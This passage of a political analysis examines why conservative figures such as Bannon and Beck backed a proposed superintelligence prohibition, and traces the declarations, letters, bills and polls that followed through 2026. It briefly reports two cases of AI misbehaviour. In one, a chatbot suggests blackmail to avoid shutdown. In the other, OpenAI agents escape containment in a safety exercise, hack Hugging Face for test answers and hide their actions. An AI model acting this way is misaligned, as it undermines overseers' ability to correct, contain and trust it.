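Beck spent most of his interview with Tegmark on the risk of humanity losing control. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. A broadcaster who merely wanted to please the public would have talked about jobs instead.

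However, people may enjoy hearing about a danger even if they do not rank it very high. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from the same paper, and it then reached 10 million views. The Blaze's headline about a countdown and a "point of no return" works similarly. So Beck had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence, though he had the same reason in 2023.

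It is harder to judge whether Bannon was following his audience, because he helped to form it. He appointed an editor to cover transhumanism when few conservatives had heard the word. Allen told Salon that even in 2025 many ordinary conservatives did not know or care about the technology, while Alex Jones and others on the fringe took the idea of runaway AI "entirely too seriously". Bannon has also taken some risk by telling listeners who admire Trump that Trump's AI policy is a trap, which suggests that he was not only trying to please them.

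A wish to please an audience is a weak explanation for why Kim and Beall signed. Kim has no radio programme, and Beall's audience is mainly officials and congressmen.

### What would separate the explanations

Bannon, Allen and Beall's earlier records rule out the explanation that they had only recently become concerned about the issue, and Beck's makes it unlikely. Moore's comments fit the change in the request much better than a revolt against the tech right, while the opposite is true of Bannon's. The five men signed for partly different reasons, so a single explanation of "the right" would probably be wrong about some of them.

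Other explanations are hard to separate because their causes all appeared between January and July 2025. In those months Trump returned to office with technology leaders backing him, Amodei made his forecast about jobs, Meta set up its superintelligence division, Congress tried to block state AI laws, and Tegmark began appearing in conservative media. Any or all of these could have led Beck to sign by October. Signers from abroad might help separate the explanations, since CBS News mentions British and European parliamentarians among them. If right-wing populists in countries with no tech right in government signed for the same reasons as Bannon, then American party politics mattered less than it seems to from Washington.

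The institute could settle part of the question by publishing whom it invited each year and who declined. If Bannon declined an invitation in 2023, something other than outreach changed his mind. If nobody invited him, he might have been willing to sign in 2023 despite Musk's involvement. A list of conservatives who refused in 2025 would also show whether the signers were typical of those the institute approached.

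Even complete records of the invitations would not show whether Bannon and Beck signed from conviction or for their audiences. They had reason to sign under either motive, and both men may have had both. The best test would be a case in which the motives conflict, for example if Trump demanded that his supporters back the AI companies and *War Room* began to lose listeners for opposing them.

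## What the signers did next, and how many Republicans agree

Bannon faced something like that test in September 2026. On Monday the 14th, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". The next day, at a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute, Bannon said the risks were potentially catastrophic. He was willing to contradict the president in public, but it is unknown whether any listeners left *War Room* over it, so the episode does not settle whether he acts from conviction or for his audience.

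A broadcaster risks little by signing a 30-word statement, so his actions over the following year are better evidence of how much he meant it. Bannon did more than the other signers on the right. In March 2026, he, Beck, Moore and Kim endorsed a second, much longer text.

### The New Orleans meeting

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. Tegmark had invited them after a trial meeting in Manhattan. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and Trump supporters in a room with people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The guest list remains private, but Joe Allen has said he was there.

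The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had gathered more than 100 technology leaders at Asilomar in California, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the conference's 23 principles. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this time it left the companies out deliberately because they tended to dominate any discussion they joined. Aguirre gave a reason that Bannon could also have given, which was that the US government, the one body that could have meaningfully controlled the companies, was now backing them.

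The participants' text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came out on 4 March with 33 principles. Only one is about prohibiting superintelligence, and it keeps both conditions from October. The others cover nearly every complaint that had brought conservatives to the subject. The declaration opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and company influence over regulators, as Bannon does. It calls for companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thinking before release, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. It says AI should empower its users rather than "enfeeble" them, which was Beck's worry about soft brains, and should not supplant families or faith communities. It is vaguest about jobs, calling for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work. Unlike Hawley, it does not propose reserving any occupation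 for humans.

At least 94 per cent of those at the meeting approved each principle. The organisers had chosen the guests and the principles are broad, which makes this level of agreement less impressive. Sanders's supporters could read "shared broadly" as a call for higher taxes, while Beck could read it as a call for cheaper goods. They would not have to face that disagreement until somebody drafted a bill.

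The declaration also brought in conservatives who had not appeared in the October publicity, including Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, and Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" (quoted in Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Toscano directly blamed a Republican administration, whereas Bannon had spoken of a trap for Trump.

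Hardin also describes the institute's plan to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were electing a senator that November, though as a charity the institute could not support any candidate. Allen, however, told Nguyen that nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement" with money or media, and that the most anyone could do was inspire one.

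### Humans First

Allen endorsed the declaration on behalf of Humans First, a campaign group that also began as an alliance of left and right but soon abandoned that approach. In March 2026, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the Humans First name. Allen represented Trump's movement, and the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

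A month later the group relaunched itself as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally beside the White House on 6 January 2021. She said in an interview in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the bipartisan version had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and even use different words.

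Some of Trump's allies suspected another reason. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The publisher Jordan Schachtel argued that somebody had rebranded an old product. The Bull Moose Project, which itself wants to ban chatbots for children, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired a few well-connected Republicans as cover. In July, Curtis (2026) repeated the charge to Townhall's conservative readers in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

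Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not funded the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that Humans First had taken nothing from him. Her reply does not contradict the account of where the group came from. Anyone seeking influence in a Republican-run Washington would have had good reason to turn it into a conservative group, though Bannon held his views before the group existed.

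By October, Humans First had an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). AI safety donors might well have wanted the export controls. They are less likely to have wanted the visa restrictions, since their field recruits researchers from all over the world, though a sceptic could answer that the restrictions would help disguise the donors' influence. Dropping its progressive half also left the group free to campaign for fewer visas, which Ornstein's friends would hardly have supported.

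Other groups were also spending money to win over conservatives. In July 2026, Public First Action, an AI safety group, announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### The letter of May 2026

On 18 May Humans First published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. They asked for an executive order for the government to test powerful AI models and decide whether companies could deploy them. They compared these models to nuclear technology and aviation, and complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public. That phrase is similar to "unelected tech leaders" in the 2023 pause letter. Many of the signers were pastors, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models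 Before Their Release*. Bannon was the only one of the five right-wing signers of the 2025 call whom press coverage of the letter named.

"This letter takes us next level," he said in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. His allies wanted more than the administration would give. Some companies had already agreed to let officials review their models before release, but even officials who liked testing had backed away from requiring the government's approval, which would let them stop a model as well as learn what it can do. Trump was due to sign an AI order a few days later, but technology billionaires talked him out of it. Democracy Now! named Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks among those who had reportedly warned him about the order.

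### Does vetting keep to the 2025 demand?

Bannon's new demand was stricter on the models that companies were selling or about to sell, which the prohibition did not cover. Under the vetting plan, officials could block a model that might help someone design a biological weapon, even if it was far from superintelligent.

The new demand was weaker on superintelligence. The 2025 signers wanted to stop anyone from developing it, while those of May 2026 asked the government to step in before deployment, when it would already exist. By Tegmark and Beck's argument, that could be too late. A rule about releasing products would not have stopped an escape during testing like the one in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what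 they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The vetting plan also gave the decision to federal officials, who could approve a superintelligence without the scientific consensus or public buy-in that the 2025 signers had required. Bannon had the most to lose from this change because the company owners had access to the president.

But he had not abandoned the prohibition, which he had endorsed again only eleven weeks earlier. The March declaration also calls for review of some highly autonomous systems before their *development*, which would be early enough to matter. The May letter is better understood as a smaller request to Trump, the one person who could grant it with a signature. Officials who had learned to test models and had the legal power to reject them would also be much better prepared to enforce a ban. The risk for the signers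 was that Trump might grant the smaller request and consider the subject closed, but he did not grant it.

### Sanders and Bannon in September

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He also wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development, and the bill would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. His ban is stricter than the one Bannon endorsed, which scientists and the public could eventually lift. The same day, OpenAI released its Astra model, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

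The following week, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he promised to slow work on the most advanced systems, citing AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it.

Sanders and Bannon spoke at the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" on 15 September, just after the chief executives had conceded part of the argument. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon followed Sanders on stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both men attacked the power of the AI billionaires. Sanders welcomed the chief executives' new promises as "a start", though not enough, but Bannon thought the executives wanted the public to carry the risk, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits.

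Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, but Bannon wanted Trump to act because he expected legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while". He was right about the pace of Congress, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. But a president can only use powers that the law already gives him, and his successor can cancel his orders, as Trump had done with Biden's AI order. If Trump had prohibited superintelligence that week, the next president could have ended the prohibition in January 2029.

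Sanders's plan also depended on votes from Republicans in Congress, who had shown no wish to support it. Bannon's plan depended on a president who had called the danger a hoax the day before.

They disagreed most sharply about China. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Bannon still wanted to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, with "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". A negotiator could combine the two positions by offering to relax the quarantine in return for a verified pause, but Bannon would then have to accept selling chips to a government he wants to isolate.

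### Trump, Johnson and "Super Intelligence"

In the posts where he used the word "hoax", Trump rejected new federal rules because AI mattered to the economy and to America's lead over China. The word implies that somebody invented the danger, perhaps as marketing. But that motive seems unlikely for Amodei and Altman, who had offered to slow their own work, which would cost their companies money.

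Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was less dismissive. He said Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race". His objection applies more to Sanders's pause, which would stop companies from improving advanced models, than to the prohibition proposed in 2025. Supporters of the prohibition would still have to persuade Johnson that the race he means is not a race to build superintelligence.

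Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump made the signers' position harder to explain by ordering the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

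In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 27 October he said he would soon ban the term "AI" from "all relevant documents". A White House spokeswoman said the new name reflected the technology's "full promise and opportunities" (Silverman (2026), in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*).

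The White House may not have been thinking of the signers. But the government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including spam filters, so a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to prohibit all AI. A bill can avoid this confusion by defining the term, but a broadcaster has to explain on air that he likes what the government calls "super intelligence" and wants to ban only what the call means by "superintelligence".

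By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on superintelligence nor a requirement for federal approval of models. The Democrats will take control of the House from Johnson in January, which should give Sanders's co-sponsor, Greg Casar, a better chance of a hearing. Trump could still veto any bill, so supporters of a ban would need many Republican votes, and Republican politicians will care what their voters think.

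### The institute's poll of 2025

The research firm Bryson Gillette conducted the poll that Tegmark cited on Beck's programme. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Few people had a settled opinion about superintelligence, so the researchers first described "superhuman AI", which they defined much as the statement's signers defined superintelligence. They told respondents that supporters promised enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

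Transformer reported that 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent said developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes these 64 per cent as "not bought in". It classes 16 per cent as ambiguous and another 16 per cent as "bought in", meaning they wanted companies to develop the technology through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

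Only 5 per cent chose "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presented this as the share who supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". Not all of the other 95 per cent wanted a ban. About 11 per cent were content with normal business processes, which arguably also describes the status quo. Together with the ambiguous group and those who gave no opinion, they made up the nearly one-third of adults who wanted neither the fastest development nor a halt.

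The 64 per cent figure is a much better measure of sympathy with the statement, but it is imperfect. Fewer than half of those respondents rejected superhuman AI permanently, as Sanders does. The answers did not mention public buy-in. They were also about what developers should do, and someone can think a company ought to wait without wanting a law to require it.

Almost every policy except leaving the companies alone had support in this poll, and many respondents supported conflicting policies. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, but regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular approaches. Two-thirds thought the chance to solve major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and the same share thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to.

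Bryson Gillette did not publish the main result by party, but it reported that Republicans and Democrats both preferred heavy regulation to any other approach, and that an immediate pause was not in either party's top three. Republicans made up 47 per cent of the people who were bought in to superhuman AI, which the researchers described as a Republican skew. If Republicans were 35 to 45 per cent of the sample, then roughly 17 to 21 per cent of them were bought in. On that estimate, the great majority of Republicans did not want companies to carry on as they were, though an unknown number of these were ambiguous rather than opposed.

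### Trump voters and Republicans in other polls

In February 2026, the institute asked about the prohibition itself in an online poll of 1,004 likely voters. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Nine per cent disagreed, and about a fifth had no clear view.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports separate results for Trump voters and voters for Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, only on a broader question. Respondents chose between a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm, and one in which AI moves fast with few heavy rules. Among Harris voters, 89 per cent chose the first vision, as did 73 per cent of Trump voters. But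 that vision combined so many appealing things that a person might choose it for children's safety alone.

If the same 16-point gap applied to the prohibition, about 61 per cent of Trump voters and 77 per cent of Harris voters would support it. This estimate comes from a poll that an advocate of the prohibition paid for, and the real gap could be wider because a government ban is harder for conservatives to accept than human control. Still, it is the closest available estimate of Republican support for the prohibition, since the independent polls with party results covered worry, risk or regulation.

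Polls mostly found the parties close together on risk. In a national survey in April 2025, 56 per cent of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and Republicans and Democrats were similarly pessimistic about AI, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, though people can call something "somewhat risky" without being very worried about it.

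The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. Majorities of both parties favoured all five, even though respondents took seriously the argument that rules might harm innovation. These results support Bannon's demand for vetting better than they support a prohibition.

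Republicans differ more from Democrats when pollsters mention speed, China or jobs. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, eight in ten voters chose careful AI development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Most Republicans agreed, though they were more likely than Democrats to favour speed (Balara 2025). This was a fairly hard test of support for caution, because the question included the main argument against it. But people who want care may also want the United States to lead in AI (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025), and Johnson appealed to that wish when he rejected a moratorium.

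Bannon warns of mass unemployment from AI, but Republican workers are less likely than Democratic ones to worry about their own jobs. In a 2026 poll of employed Americans, 32 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*. The gap might reflect the work that each party's supporters do, as ScienceBlog suggests, or Republicans' greater confidence in the economy under their own president.

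Even a large majority may have little effect on Republican politicians if few people base their vote on the issue. A voter can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal and then choose a candidate for his views on immigration or prices. Weakly held opinions can also change when a trusted leader takes a side. All of these polls came before September 2026, when Trump told his supporters that the danger was a hoax and used the word "superintelligence" for a technology he wanted them to celebrate.
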